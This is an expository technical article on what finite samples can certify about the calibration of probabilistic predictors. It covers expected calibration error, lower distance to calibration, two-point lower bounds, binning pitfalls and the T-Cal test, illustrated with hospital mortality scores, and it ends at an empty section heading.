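# Testing and auditing calibration: what finite samples can and cannot certify

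## What does it mean to test whether a predictor is calibrated?

A predictor is a function that assigns each input a probability between 0 and 1 that some outcome is positive. Weather services publish such probabilities for rain, and hospitals compute them for death or readmission. A predictor is calibrated if, for every value v it uses, the outcome is positive with probability exactly v among the inputs that receive the prediction v. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of heart disease, where exactly 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the disease. This definition concerns a whole population, but in practice we have only a finite sample of predictions and outcomes. Calibration testing studies what such a sample can establish.

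Suppose a hospital scores every patient at admission for the risk of death within 180 days. The input x is what the hospital knows about the patient, the prediction v = f(x) is the score, and the outcome y is 1 if the patient dies in that time and 0 otherwise. D is the joint distribution of v and y. The score is calibrated if E[y | v = t] = t for every value t that it takes. Suppose 60% of patients receive 0.1, 30% receive 0.3 and 10% receive 0.7, while the true death rates in these groups are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The score is right for the first group, but it is not calibrated because it is too low for the second and too high for the third.

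The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these gaps over the population:

ECE(D) = E[ | E[y | v] − v | ]

For the hospital, the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. Real scores can be much worse. *Development and external validation of an admission-based model for 180-day mortality* reports a test of one such score, for diabetic patients with heart attacks, on 2,155 people who were not in the data used to build it. Of these, 563 died, and the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.652, so the model had predicted about 860 deaths. Its average predicted risk was 40%, while the actual death rate was 26%. This 14-point gap implies an ECE of at least about 0.14 on those patients, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average but not in the ECE.

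### Four tasks

"Checking the calibration" of the hospital's score could mean any of four tasks, and the number of patients an auditor (whoever checks a given predictor from samples) needs depends on which is meant. In testing, the auditor fixes ε in advance and must answer yes if the score is calibrated and no if it is at least ε away from calibrated. In tolerant testing, the auditor must answer yes if the calibration error is at most ε₂ and no if it is at least ε₁. In estimation, the auditor must report the calibration error to within ε, which is how Qiao (2026) defines the task in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*. Learning requires producing a new calibrated predictor.

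An estimate accurate to better than half the gap between ε₂ and ε₁ settles the tolerant test, because the auditor can compare it with the midpoint. A tolerant tester with ε₂ = 0 is a plain tester. So estimation is at least as hard as tolerant testing, which is at least as hard as plain testing. Tolerant testing can require far more samples than plain testing. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies the related problem of testing whether an unknown distribution over n possible values matches a given reference. The plain test takes on the order of √n samples, or about a thousand (up to constants) when there are a million values. If the test must also accept distributions half as far off as those it must reject, it needs only slightly fewer than n samples. Whether tolerance adds as much to the sample requirement for calibration depends on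 how one measures the error.

Learning a calibrated predictor does not fit on this scale. Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* that a predictor is calibrated if it ignores its input and always returns the population mean. A score of 26% for every patient in the heart-attack cohort would have been calibrated on that cohort but useless for deciding whom to treat first. Learning is nontrivial only when the predictor must also meet another requirement, such as accuracy or calibration within groups. Learning a new predictor also would not help the hospital assess the score it already uses.

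### The formal tester

Every task except learning requires a measure of how far a predictor is from calibrated. No finite sample is enough to test the obvious measure, ECE, in general, so Hu and colleagues use the lower distance to calibration instead. Suppose we replace each prediction v with a number u, chosen, possibly at random, based on v and the outcome y, so that the new predictions are calibrated. The lower distance is the smallest average shift E|u − v| that achieves this. In the three-class example, moving 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.7 to 0.6 makes the predictions calibrated with an average shift of 0.04. For any predictor, replacing each prediction with the average outcome among the cases that received it gives calibrated predictions with an average shift equal to the ECE, so the lower distance never exceeds the ECE.

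Hu and colleagues then define an ε-calibration tester as an algorithm that receives n independent pairs (v, y) from an unknown D and meets two conditions:

- if D is calibrated, so that its lower distance is 0, the algorithm returns "yes" with probability at least 2/3;
- if the lower distance of D is at least ε, the algorithm returns "no" with probability at least 2/3.

No condition applies to scores strictly between 0 and ε, for which either answer is acceptable.

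A typical tester computes some calibration error on the sample and accepts if the error is at most a set threshold. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) defines a calibration test this way. The threshold must be above zero because even a calibrated predictor usually shows some error on a finite sample. For example, if ten patients correctly receive a score of 0.3 for their risk of death, exactly three of them die only 27% of the time. Hu and colleagues give a tester for the lower distance that runs in time nearly linear in the sample size.

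An auditor who needs a success probability above 2/3, as in a medical audit, can split a larger sample into m separate batches, run the tester on each and return the majority answer. Canonne (2024), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, calculates how many batches are needed. Each run is right with probability at least 2/3, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials strays from its mean, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2m(2/3 − 1/2)²) = exp(−m/18). This is at most δ once m reaches 18 ln(1/δ). Raising the success probability from 2/3 to 1 − δ therefore takes O(log 1/δ) times as many samples. For δ = 0.01 the formula gives 83 runs, but the exact binomial probabilities show that fewer than 50 are enough.

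### A cheap check before learning

The form of this definition comes from property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how to tell whether a large object has some property or differs substantially from every object that has it. *Property Testing* (Ron, 2008) describes a test either as a relaxed decision, for objects too large to examine in full, or as a relaxed form of learning, where learning means producing a good approximation to the object. On the second view, a quick test can check whether any good hypothesis of a certain kind exists before a learning algorithm is run to find one. When a learner can output an approximation that itself has the property, testing never needs many more examples than learning, because the tester can run the learner and check the result on a few fresh examples.

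Testing often takes far fewer examples than learning. In *Active Property Testing*, Balcan, Blais and colleagues consider functions on a line that equal 1 on at most d separate intervals and 0 elsewhere. Learning such a function takes a number of labelled examples proportional to d, while testing whether a function has this form takes about √d random examples when the inputs are uniform. For d = 10,000, that is on the order of 100 examples for testing and 10,000 for learning, ignoring constants and the dependence on ε.

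Many property testing algorithms can query an object at any point, but a hospital auditor cannot. In a medical example from Balcan and colleagues, researchers can run a diagnostic test on any patient in a database, but they cannot find out whether the same patient would still have the disease at a different age or with a different family history. The calibration tester of Hu and colleagues therefore uses only random cases.

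This is a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the predictor is calibrated and the alternative is that it is at least ε from calibrated. According to Canonne, classical tests typically fix the rate of false alarms first and have guarantees that hold in the limit of large samples, whereas a property tester must control both false alarms and missed failures at a stated finite sample size n.

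### What a "yes" means

No test can reliably decide between "calibrated" and "not calibrated" with no gap in between, because a score can be miscalibrated by too little for the sample to show it. Suppose a score gives 0.3 to every patient, and the true death rate is 0.3 in one hospital and 0.3001 in another. We can simulate both hospitals with the same random numbers, so that a patient dies in the first if the number is below 0.3 and in the second if it is below 0.3001. Each patient's outcome then differs between the hospitals with probability 0.0001, so the two samples of 1,000 patients are identical with probability at least 0.9. Any test gives the same answer on identical samples, so a test that accepts the score as calibrated in the first hospital with probability 2/3 must also accept it in the second with probability at least 0.56. A larger sample does not solve the problem, because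 for any sample size we can choose a death rate even closer to 0.3.

This is why the test has a parameter ε. A "yes" is evidence that the score is not ε-far from calibrated, but not that it is perfectly calibrated, since a score at distance ε/2 may also get a "yes". A "no" from a plain tester is evidence only that the error is not exactly zero, which was already almost certain for a real hospital score. Rejecting a score because its error is materially large requires the tolerant version.

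A "yes" is even weaker evidence of calibration when nobody has worked out which ε the sample could have detected. *Comparison of qSOFA Score and NEWS for Predicting Hospital Admission and Mortality* applied the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a classical test that sorts patients into risk classes and compares expected with observed events, to two emergency-department scores. Only 19 patients died, and many of the ten risk classes had an expected count below one death. The study describes the mortality result as uninformative, even though the p-values of 0.998 and 0.993 look like excellent calibration.

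### The price of one coin

Hu and colleagues use a coin-flip argument to derive a basic limit on how small ε can be for a given number of patients. Let the score v be 1/2 + ε for every patient. In the first world, each patient dies with probability 1/2 + ε, and the score is calibrated. In the second, the probability is 1/2, and the lower distance is exactly ε. This is because any calibrated replacement u must average to the death rate, 1/2, so the average shift E|u − v| is at least |1/2 − (1/2 + ε)| = ε, and setting u = 1/2 for everyone attains this minimum. A tester must return "yes" in the first world and "no" in the second, each with probability at least 2/3.

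Whether that is possible depends on how much the samples from the two worlds differ. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference P(S) − Q(S) over all events S. For a single patient in the two worlds, it equals ε. A deterministic test defines an event, the set of samples on which it returns "yes". Its probability of returning "yes" can therefore be higher in the first world than in the second by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the two n-patient samples. The same bound holds for a randomized test, by averaging over its internal randomness. The tester must return "yes" with probability at least 2/3 in the first world and at most 1/3 in the second, so the distance between the n-patient distributions must be at least 1/3.

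This is the two-point argument, which statisticians associate with Lucien Le Cam. One finds two distributions that require opposite answers, then shows that n samples from one are too similar to n samples from the other for a test to tell them apart reliably.

We still need to bound how fast the total variation distance grows with n. It grows at most n-fold, to nε, which gives n ≥ 1/(3ε), or seven patients for ε = 0.05. This bound is true but far too weak. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of ln(P/Q), gives a better one because it adds up over independent patients. For the two coins it is ½ ln(1/(1 − 4ε²)) per patient, or about 2ε². By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total variation distance is at most half the total divergence, or about nε². Since the distance must be at least 1/3, n must be at least about 1/(9ε²).

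The rate 1/ε² is also achievable for this pair of worlds if the auditor counts deaths and returns "yes" when the fraction exceeds 1/2 + ε/2. The expected counts differ by nε, while chance moves each count by about √n/2. With 400 patients and ε = 0.05, the expected counts are 220 and 200 deaths, each give or take 10. The last two columns below use the normal approximation.

| ε | Two-point lower bound | Counting deaths, error 1/3 in each world | Counting deaths, error 5% in each world |
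|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 patients | about 75 | about 1,080 |
| 0.01 | 1,111 patients | about 1,860 | about 27,000 |

Making the tolerance five times smaller requires twenty-five times as many patients. At ε = 0.05, getting the error down to 1% takes about 2,200 patients with one count over the whole sample, but over 6,000 with the majority vote over 83 batches of 75.

The limit also holds if ECE replaces the lower distance, since a one-value score that is off by ε has an ECE of ε too. It holds even if the auditor sees the patients' records, because both worlds can be set up so that the records carry no information about who dies. In the tolerant version, the limit depends on the gap between the thresholds. If the score is 1/2 + ε₁ for everyone and the death rate is either 1/2 or 1/2 + (ε₁ − ε₂), the errors are ε₁ and ε₂, and the auditor faces the same two coins with ε₁ − ε₂ in place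 of ε. Accepting scores with an error up to 0.04 while rejecting those at 0.05 or more therefore requires at least as many samples as the 0.01 row of the table.

### What the auditor may see

Counting deaths requires only pairs of prediction and outcome. Błasiok and colleagues call this prediction-only access, and it is enough for most calibration measures. A hospital could release such pairs without the patients' records. Under their stronger regime, sample access, the auditor sees triples of input, prediction and outcome. Some definitions of calibration error require this because they depend on the inputs behind the predictions, which the pairs leave out. Qiao also lets the auditor query the predictor on inputs of the auditor's choice, which is feasible when the hospital hands over the scoring software, but the outcomes still come only from random cases.

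Checking calibration within groups requires the pair and a record of which groups the patient belongs to. A group is a set of inputs, described by a function that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Groups may overlap, as women over 70 and patients with diabetes do. *Deriving the anticholinergic medication index for delirium and falls in older people* reports that its model of hospital admissions underestimated risk in external validation. Overall, there were about 7% more admissions than predicted, and the underestimate was slightly greater in the most deprived fifth of patients.

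Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a given family. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it in an approximate form. Within each group, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the members, the average true probability among those who receive a score of v must be within α of v. The paper's toy example shows what ordinary calibration misses. If everyone in a population receives a score of 1/2, but one identifiable half is certain to have the outcome and the other half is certain not to, the score is calibrated overall but wrong by 1/2 for every person.

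The number of samples needed to check many groups depends on how rich the family of groups is. The usual measure of richness is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can split in every possible way. For example, suppose the family consists of all groups of the form "patients aged between a and b". For two patients of different ages, some age band contains both, either one alone, or neither. For three patients, no band contains the youngest and the oldest but not the one in the middle, so the VC dimension is 2. If the groups are unions of up to d bands, it is 2d. A finite list of m groups has VC dimension at most log₂ m, because splitting k patients in every way takes 2ᵏ different groups. A list of 1,000 groups therefore has VC dimension at most 9.

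## Why can no finite sample certify a low expected calibration error?

The ECE depends on the true outcome rate at each predicted value. If a hospital's score takes only the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, an auditor can estimate the three death rates by counting deaths among the many patients who share a score. But a logistic regression or a neural network may give one patient a score of 0.48213907 and never return that number again, and that patient's death or survival is very weak evidence about the death rate at that value. When no prediction repeats, a calibrated score and a badly miscalibrated one can produce the same data.

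### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the score takes N evenly spaced values between 1/3 and 2/3, and each patient is equally likely to receive any of them. In world A, a patient with score v dies with probability v, independently of everyone else. The score is calibrated, so its ECE is 0.

In world B, we toss one biased coin for each value v before any patient arrives. With probability v, everyone who ever receives that score dies; otherwise, they all survive. The tosses produce a fixed table with one outcome for each value, so the true death rate at v is either 1 or 0. The gap between rate and prediction is 1 − v with probability v, and v with probability 1 − v, so its expected size is 2v(1 − v). This is between 4/9 and 1/2 for every v in the range and averages about 0.48. No table has an ECE below 1/3, and when N is large, almost every table has an ECE close to 0.48.

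We now draw n patients in each world, with the same scores in both and the same coin toss the first time each score appears. The samples can differ only when a score repeats, because we then toss a new coin in world A but copy the earlier outcome in world B. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of patients, and each pair shares a score with probability 1/N, so the probability that any score repeats is at most n(n − 1)/(2N). For n = 1,000 and N = one billion, this is about 0.0005.

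The samples from worlds A and B are almost always identical, so a tester that accepts world A with probability at least 2/3 also accepts world B with probability at least 0.666, averaged over the possible tables. It should accept world B with probability at most 1/3. Tables with an ECE below 4/9 are too rare to account for the excess, so the tester must fail on at least one table with an ECE of at least 4/9.

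The test can succeed only if repeats are reasonably likely, which requires n to be at least about √(2N/3), or 26,000 patients when N is one billion. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) similarly states that estimating the ECE can take a number of samples on the order of the square root of the number of possible inputs. Once scores repeat, the two worlds are easy to tell apart, because two patients with the same score always share an outcome in world B but have different outcomes about 48% of the time in world A. Among 100,000 patients we expect about five such pairs, and all five would agree in world A only about 4% of the time. But N can be much larger than a billion. Double-precision arithmetic, a common format for such scores, can represent about 3 × 10¹⁵ evenly spaced values in this range, which raises the minimum to about 45 million patients.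 Since N can be as large as we like, no sample size is enough for every score.

Gopalan and Hu prove that the ECE equals the total variation distance between the real pair (v, y) and a simulated pair in which y is 1 with probability v. In world B this distance is about 0.48 for a single patient, so an auditor who had the table could recognise world B from a handful of patients. Every outcome would match the table, whereas in world A only about half would. The worlds are hard to distinguish in practice because the auditor has to learn the table from the sample. Any assignment of outcomes to the N values is possible, so the family of candidate tables has VC dimension N.

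### Continuous curves and recalibrated scores

In world B the death rate jumps between 0 and 1 from one score to the next, which no hospital would expect. Requiring the true rate to be a continuous function of the score does not solve the problem, as Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, proved. They replace the random table with sine waves. The predictions are uniform between 0 and 1, and in the calibrated world the true rate at v is v. In the i-th miscalibrated world, the true rate for v between 1/4 and 3/4 is

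v + √(v(1 − v)/3) · sin(2πi(v − 1/4)),

and it is v elsewhere. Each of these curves is continuous and has an ECE of about 0.09. (The paper gives a lower bound of 0.1 because its definition counts the error once for each of the two outcomes.) A fast wave alternates between rates that are too high and too low, and a sample is too sparse to show the alternation.

Lee and colleagues use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sample in a miscalibrated world divided by its probability in the calibrated one. They average this ratio over the first M waves. In the calibrated world, the average has mean 1 and variance ((13/12)ⁿ − 1)/M, because the waves are orthogonal and so the cross terms vanish. For any n, a large enough M makes this variance as small as we like. Almost every sample is then about as likely under a randomly chosen wave as under perfect calibration, so a test returns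 "yes" about equally often in both cases. With 1,000 patients, about 6 × 10³⁶ waves keep the difference between these two rates below 0.1. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore miss some miscalibrated curve about 95% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting one score in twenty at random.

The same ambiguity limits attempts to repair a score. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) studies algorithms that use n labelled cases to correct an existing score. The goal is a guarantee that holds for every score and every distribution: with probability at least 1 − α, the corrected score of a new case is within εₙ of the true rate at that score, where εₙ shrinks to 0 as n grows. The paper proves that no algorithm can provide this guarantee if it always maps different scores to different scores. Platt scaling, which fits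 a logistic curve from old scores to new ones, is one such algorithm.

The proof turns the guarantee into a confidence interval. If the corrected score is within εₙ of the true rate, then an interval of width 2εₙ around it covers the true rate at the original score. But suppose the score can take every value in some range, and a method produces intervals that cover the true rate with probability at least 1 − α under every distribution. Then there is a distribution on which the intervals' average width is at least 0.5 − α. For α = 0.1, εₙ therefore stays at 0.2 or more however many cases the algorithm receives. The intervals must be wide because, at a score that has not appeared before, the data are compatible with a true rate of 1/2 and also with one of 0 or 1.

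In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) give a version for finite samples. They consider any procedure that takes n cases and returns a predictor whose ECE is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. If c and δ are small and the outcomes are still somewhat random given the inputs, the procedure must usually return a predictor that gives nearly all cases one of at most n² values (one million for n = 1,000). This limit fits the two-world example, in which repeats become common once N is no larger than about n².

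This result also rules out a general test of the ECE, because such a test would give us a procedure that the result shows to be impossible. We could train any model on half of the data, test its ECE on the other half, return the model if it passed, and otherwise return a constant. Rossellini and colleagues conclude that the ECE is testable only for piecewise constant predictors, which assign the same value to whole sets of inputs. An ordinary logistic regression on a continuous input such as blood pressure is not piecewise constant, even after Platt scaling. A logistic regression on ten yes-or-no inputs is piecewise constant, since it takes at most 1,024 values.

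### A tiny change in the predictions

The ECE is also discontinuous. An arbitrarily small change in the predictions can change it by almost 1/2. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are certain to die, the other half are certain to survive, and everyone gets a score of 0.5. The score is calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If the score changes to 0.501 for the patients who will die and 0.499 for those who will survive, the death rate is 1 at the first value and 0 at the second. Each score then differs from the death rate by 0.499, so the ECE is 0.499. Błasiok and colleagues show that, in general, moving the two predictions to 1/2 ± ε raises the ECE from 0 to 1/2 − ε, however small ε is.

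According to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024), when there are finitely many inputs, the ECE can be discontinuous only at predictors that give the same probability to more than one input. These predictors form a set of measure zero, so a predictor chosen at random would almost never be one of them, but they include nearly all the calibrated predictors, which a test is supposed to accept. A calibrated predictor that gives every input a different probability must give each input its true probability. Every other calibrated predictor, including the constant score in the example, gives the same probability to more than one input.

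A large ECE can therefore occur when the predictions are far from calibrated or, as Gopalan and Hu point out, when an infinitesimal change might make them perfectly calibrated. World B, with an ECE of 0.48, is close to the second case. Suppose we cut the range of scores into 1,000 intervals of a million values each and replace every score with the true death rate in its interval. The new score is calibrated, but the average change is almost certainly less than 0.001.

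### What binning measures

In practice, auditors group similar predictions into bins, compare the average prediction with the observed rate in each bin, and average the gaps. This avoids the need for repeated predictions, but it measures the calibration error of a coarser predictor, which replaces each prediction with the average prediction in its bin (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*).

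The coarser predictor never has a larger error than the original, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. Suppose half the patients in a bin have scores 0.1 too high and the other half have scores 0.1 too low. The bin then contributes nothing to the binned error, although every score in it is wrong by 0.1. Kumar and colleagues prove that for any choice of bins and any continuous one-to-one score, there is a distribution with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49.

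Sampling noise has the opposite effect. A bin with few patients shows a gap even if the score is calibrated, and the gaps grow as the bins become smaller. The table gives the average result an auditor would get from 1,000 patients in the two-world example with N equal to one billion. The results are nearly the same in both worlds because the samples are almost always identical.

| Number of bins | Patients per bin | Reported ECE in either world |
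|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | about 0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | about 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 0.48 |

The true ECE is 0 in world A and 0.48 in world B. With one patient per bin, the reported figure happens to be right for world B, but it is only the average difference between each patient's predicted probability and single outcome. Hu and colleagues call the empirical ECE "typically meaningless" for continuous predictions, because each predicted value almost surely appears only once.

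With equal-width bins, the estimated error also depends on where the boundaries fall. For the score that takes the values 0.499 and 0.501, 15 bins put both values in the middle bin and give an error of 0. With 16 bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the error is 0.499. The problem is less extreme with real models, but Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

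Kumar and colleagues tested the effect on an image classifier that they had recalibrated with Platt scaling. They used 25,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to measure the error of the classifier's confidence in its top answer. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02. It rose as they added bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice as high. (They used the root-mean-square gap, but found the same pattern with the ECE.)

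A finite sample can establish that the ECE of a continuous score is high, but not that it is low. Binning cannot raise the true error, so a binned error clearly larger than sampling noise is evidence that the ECE is at least that large. The 14-point gap between predicted and actual deaths in the heart-attack cohort is an example with a single bin.

### Three ways out

An auditor can avoid the problem by auditing only scores that take few values. A hospital could round its scores before anyone uses them, so that doctors see only the rounded scores. Every patient in a bin then has the same score, so no error is hidden within the bin. Gupta and colleagues give a bound on the difference between the observed and true rates that holds for all values at once. With ten values, 1,000 patients at each and 90% confidence, the bound is about 0.07 at worst. However, doctors can no longer use the score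 to distinguish between patients in the same bin.

If the score must stay continuous, the auditor can assume that the true rate changes smoothly with it. Lee and colleagues use a Hölder condition, which limits how fast the gap between the true rate and the prediction can vary and so excludes very fast waves. Their test can then detect a large enough error, at a rate that depends on the degree of smoothness. But the auditor has to assume this condition, because it concerns the unknown distribution. Lee and colleagues argue that it is plausible for neural image classifiers, but their argument depends on another assumption, about the shape of the image classes, that they call "essentially unverifiable". They expect the condition to fail badly when the predictor has obvious jumps, as a decision tree trained on discrete features may. In that case their test still rarely rejects a calibrated predictor,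 but it may accept a miscalibrated one.

The remaining option is to replace the ECE with a measure that does not depend on the true rate at each separate value. Three such measures are the lower distance to calibration; the smooth calibration error, which compares predictions and outcomes using only weights that vary gradually with the prediction; and the cutoff calibration error of Rossellini and colleagues, which compares them over whole intervals of predictions. All three are close to 0 in world B, so a test based on any of them does not need to distinguish the two worlds.

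## How many samples are needed if the predictor takes few values or its errors vary smoothly?

A hospital can make its score's ECE testable by rounding the score to a limited number of values, t, or by assuming that the error changes gradually with the score. In both cases, the number of patients an auditor needs depends on how many separate errors the score could make. A score with t values can be too high at some and too low at others in 2ᵗ patterns, and the auditor does not know in advance which pattern it has.

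### Random errors at t values

Hu and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Their score takes t evenly spaced values between 1/3 and 2/3, all equally common. In the calibrated world, patients with score v die with probability v. In a miscalibrated world, a fair coin toss for each value sets its true death rate to v + α or v − α. Every such world has an ECE of exactly α, so a tester for the ECE with ε = α must output "no" with probability at least 2/3 in each of them, and therefore also in one drawn at random.

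As in the earlier two-world example, only patients who share a score are informative, here because the same coin toss set their death rate. Let r = y − v be a patient's residual. For two patients with the same score, the product of their residuals averages 0 in the calibrated world and α² in every miscalibrated one.

A sample of n patients contains about n²/(2t) pairs with the same score. If the predictor is miscalibrated, the sum of the products over these pairs averages α²n²/(2t), with random variation proportional to n/√t. The error therefore becomes detectable once n is on the order of √t/α².

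No other test can do much better. As in the sine-wave argument, let R be the likelihood ratio averaged over the miscalibrated worlds, which has mean 1 in the calibrated world. The total variation distance between the two sample distributions is at most half the standard deviation of R. To find the average of R², we compare two independent sets of coin tosses, θ and θ′, with every entry +1 or −1. A single patient contributes a factor of

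1 + (α²/t) · Σᵢ cᵢ θᵢθ′ᵢ,

where cᵢ = 1/(vᵢ(1 − vᵢ)) lies between 4 and 4.5. For n patients we raise this factor to the power n and average over the coins. If all the signs had to agree, the sum would be about 4t and the result would grow like exp(4nα²), which is the one-coin problem from before. But the products θᵢθ′ᵢ are themselves independent fair signs, so they mostly cancel. Using 1 + x ≤ eˣ, and the fact that a fair sign σ satisfies E[exp(xσ)] ≤ exp(x²/2), Hu and colleagues obtain

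total variation distance ≤ ½ √(exp(11α⁴n²/t) − 1).

A tester needs this distance to be at least 1/3, so n must be at least about 0.18 √t/α². For t = 100 and α = 0.05, √t/α² is 4,000 and the bound is about 730 patients. By the normal approximation, the sum over pairs needs about 1,250 patients to give the right answer two times in three in both worlds. So the best possible test needs between about 730 and 1,250 patients in this example.

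### Detecting an error without locating it

Learning the death rate at every value takes far more data than testing. By the one-coin argument, telling v + α from v − α takes on the order of 1/α² patients at each value v, so t values take on the order of t/α². For t = 100 and α = 0.05, this is 40,000 patients, ten times the 4,000 for testing (again up to constants). Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the observed rate in its bin, has a guarantee of nearly the same form. According to *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025), its squared calibration error with K bins and n patients is at most on the order of K log(n/K)/n. Setting this equal to α² gives n on the order of K/α², apart from the logarithm.

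With 4,000 patients, an auditor can usually detect the miscalibration but can't reliably tell its direction at each value. The sum over pairs averages 200 in a miscalibrated world, with a standard deviation of about 92, and 0 in the calibrated world, with a standard deviation of about 68. A test based on this sum with a 5% false alarm rate therefore detects the error about 80% of the time. But each value has only about 40 patients, so each observed death rate has a standard deviation of about 0.08, which is larger than the error of 0.05. If the auditor used these rates to guess the direction of the error at each of the 100 values, about 26 guesses would be wrong. With 40,000 patients, about two would be wrong.

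A more familiar method tests each value separately. For predictors with few values, Lee and colleagues run an exact binomial test on each value and divide the permitted false alarm rate by the number of values. With 100 values, each test may raise a false alarm only 0.05% of the time. In the example with 4,000 patients, I estimate from the normal approximation that this method detects the error only about one time in five.

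 The separate tests do better when a single value carries a large error, and they also name that value.

The √N rate for testing whether a distribution over N values matches a reference arises for the same reason. Kipnis notes in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) that repeated values in a sample reveal a departure from the uniform distribution even when most values never appear, while estimating the distribution takes on the order of N samples.

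### From few values to smooth errors

If the score is continuous, a smoothness assumption limits the number of separate errors. Let g(v) = E[y | v] − v be the gap between the true rate and the prediction. For an exponent s of at most 1, the Hölder condition requires

|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|ˢ

for all scores a and b, with a fixed constant L. When s = 1 and L = 1, the gaps at scores 0.30 and 0.32 can differ by at most 0.02. When s = 1/2, they can differ by up to 0.14. For s between 1 and 2, the condition applies to the slope of g, with exponent s − 1. A larger s means a smoother gap.

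An error of size α that changes sign must then extend over a range of scores roughly α^(1/s) wide, so at most about α^(−1/s) independent errors fit between 0 and 1. Substituting this number for t in √t/α² gives α^(−2 − 1/(2s)), or α^(−2.5) for s = 1. With α = 0.05 and s = 1, at most about 20 independent errors fit, and the auditor needs on the order of 1,800 patients. Lee and colleagues prove their lower bound this way, by covering part of the range with smooth bumps and giving each a random sign.

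Their test, T-Cal, matches this bound. The null hypothesis is that g is 0 for almost every score. The alternative is that g satisfies the Hölder condition and the ECE is at least ε. T-Cal divides the range of scores into m equal bins. If bin i contains Nᵢ patients with an average residual r̄ᵢ, the test computes

T = Σᵢ (Nᵢ/n) · [ r̄ᵢ² − (1/Nᵢ²) Σⱼ rⱼ² ],

where the inner sum runs over the patients in bin i. It rejects calibration if T exceeds a threshold. The first term estimates the mean squared gap, and the second removes the part of it due to chance. Expanding the square shows what remains, which is the products of residuals for pairs of different patients in the same bin, divided by nNᵢ. T-Cal is thus a weighted version of the sum over pairs, with bins in place of repeated values.

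### Why the correction matters

Without the second term, the statistic can be smaller for a miscalibrated score than for a calibrated one. Consider bins of two patients who all have a score of 0.3. If the score is calibrated, r² averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the uncorrected r̄² averages half of that, 0.105. If the true death rate is 0.25, r² averages only 0.19, because outcomes vary less when the rate is further from 1/2. r̄² then averages about 0.096, even though it includes the squared gap between the score and the death rate, 0.0025. A test that rejects when the statistic is large would therefore reject the calibrated score more often. The corrected version averages 0 for the calibrated score and 0.00125 for the miscalibrated one. In this example the reversal disappears once each bin holds more than nine patients.

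Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen across a range of scores. In their example, the true rate is below the score for some predictions under 1/2 and above it for some over 1/2. When s is between 1/4 and 1/2 and the number of bins is the best one for the corrected test, the mean of the uncorrected statistic is no larger under miscalibration than under calibration for all large n. A simulation with 10,000 cases showed the same reversal. They point out that a different number of bins can avoid it, so the example shows that bias can be a problem but doesn't prove that every uncorrected test fails.

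### The number of bins and the detectable error

Errors that change sign within a bin can cancel, so wide bins may miss them, but narrow bins contain few pairs. With m bins, the hidden part of the error is at most on the order of m^(−s). Chance moves T by about √m/n, so the squared error must exceed that amount to be detected. Setting m^(−2s) = √m/n balances the two limits and gives m = n^(2/(4s+1)), with a detectable error on the order of n^(−2s/(4s+1)). For 10,000 patients and s = 1, this is 39 bins and an error of 0.025 times a constant.

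A classifier with K classes predicts K probabilities that sum to 1, so the predictions vary in K − 1 dimensions. T-Cal uses m^(K−1) bins, with m = n^(2/(4s+K−1)), and detects an error on the order of n^(−2s/(4s+K−1)). The sample sizes in the table come from this error formula with all constants set to 1, so they are useful only for comparing rows.

| Smoothness s | Classes K | Order of n | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 |
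|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | ε^(−2.25) | 850 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 2 | ε^(−2.5) | 1,800 | 100,000 |
| 1/2 | 2 | ε^(−3) | 8,000 | 1 million |
| 1 | 3 | ε^(−3) | 8,000 | 1 million |
| 1 | 10 | ε^(−6.5) | 290 million | 10 trillion |

With two classes, the number of samples needed approaches the single-coin rate of 1/ε² as the smoothness s grows. Testing the whole vector of probabilities for ten classes takes too many samples to be practical at any useful accuracy, which is one reason auditors often test only the probability of the top answer.

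The guarantee on missed errors also requires the predictions to be spread over the whole range, with a density bounded above and below. An image classifier that is nearly certain about most images does not satisfy this condition well.

The theorem's threshold is also very conservative. For 10,000 evenly spread predictions and 39 bins, it is more than ten times the level that would produce a 5% false alarm rate. Lee and colleagues recommend setting the threshold by simulation instead. The auditor repeatedly resamples the predictions, draws an artificial outcome for each with the predicted probability, and recomputes T. The auditor then sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of the simulated values of T exceed.

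The error T-Cal can tolerate under the null hypothesis is on the order of n^(−2s/(4s+K−1)), which shrinks as the sample grows. T-Cal is therefore not a tolerant tester for fixed limits, such as accepting an ECE of 0.04 and rejecting 0.05.

### When the smoothness is unknown

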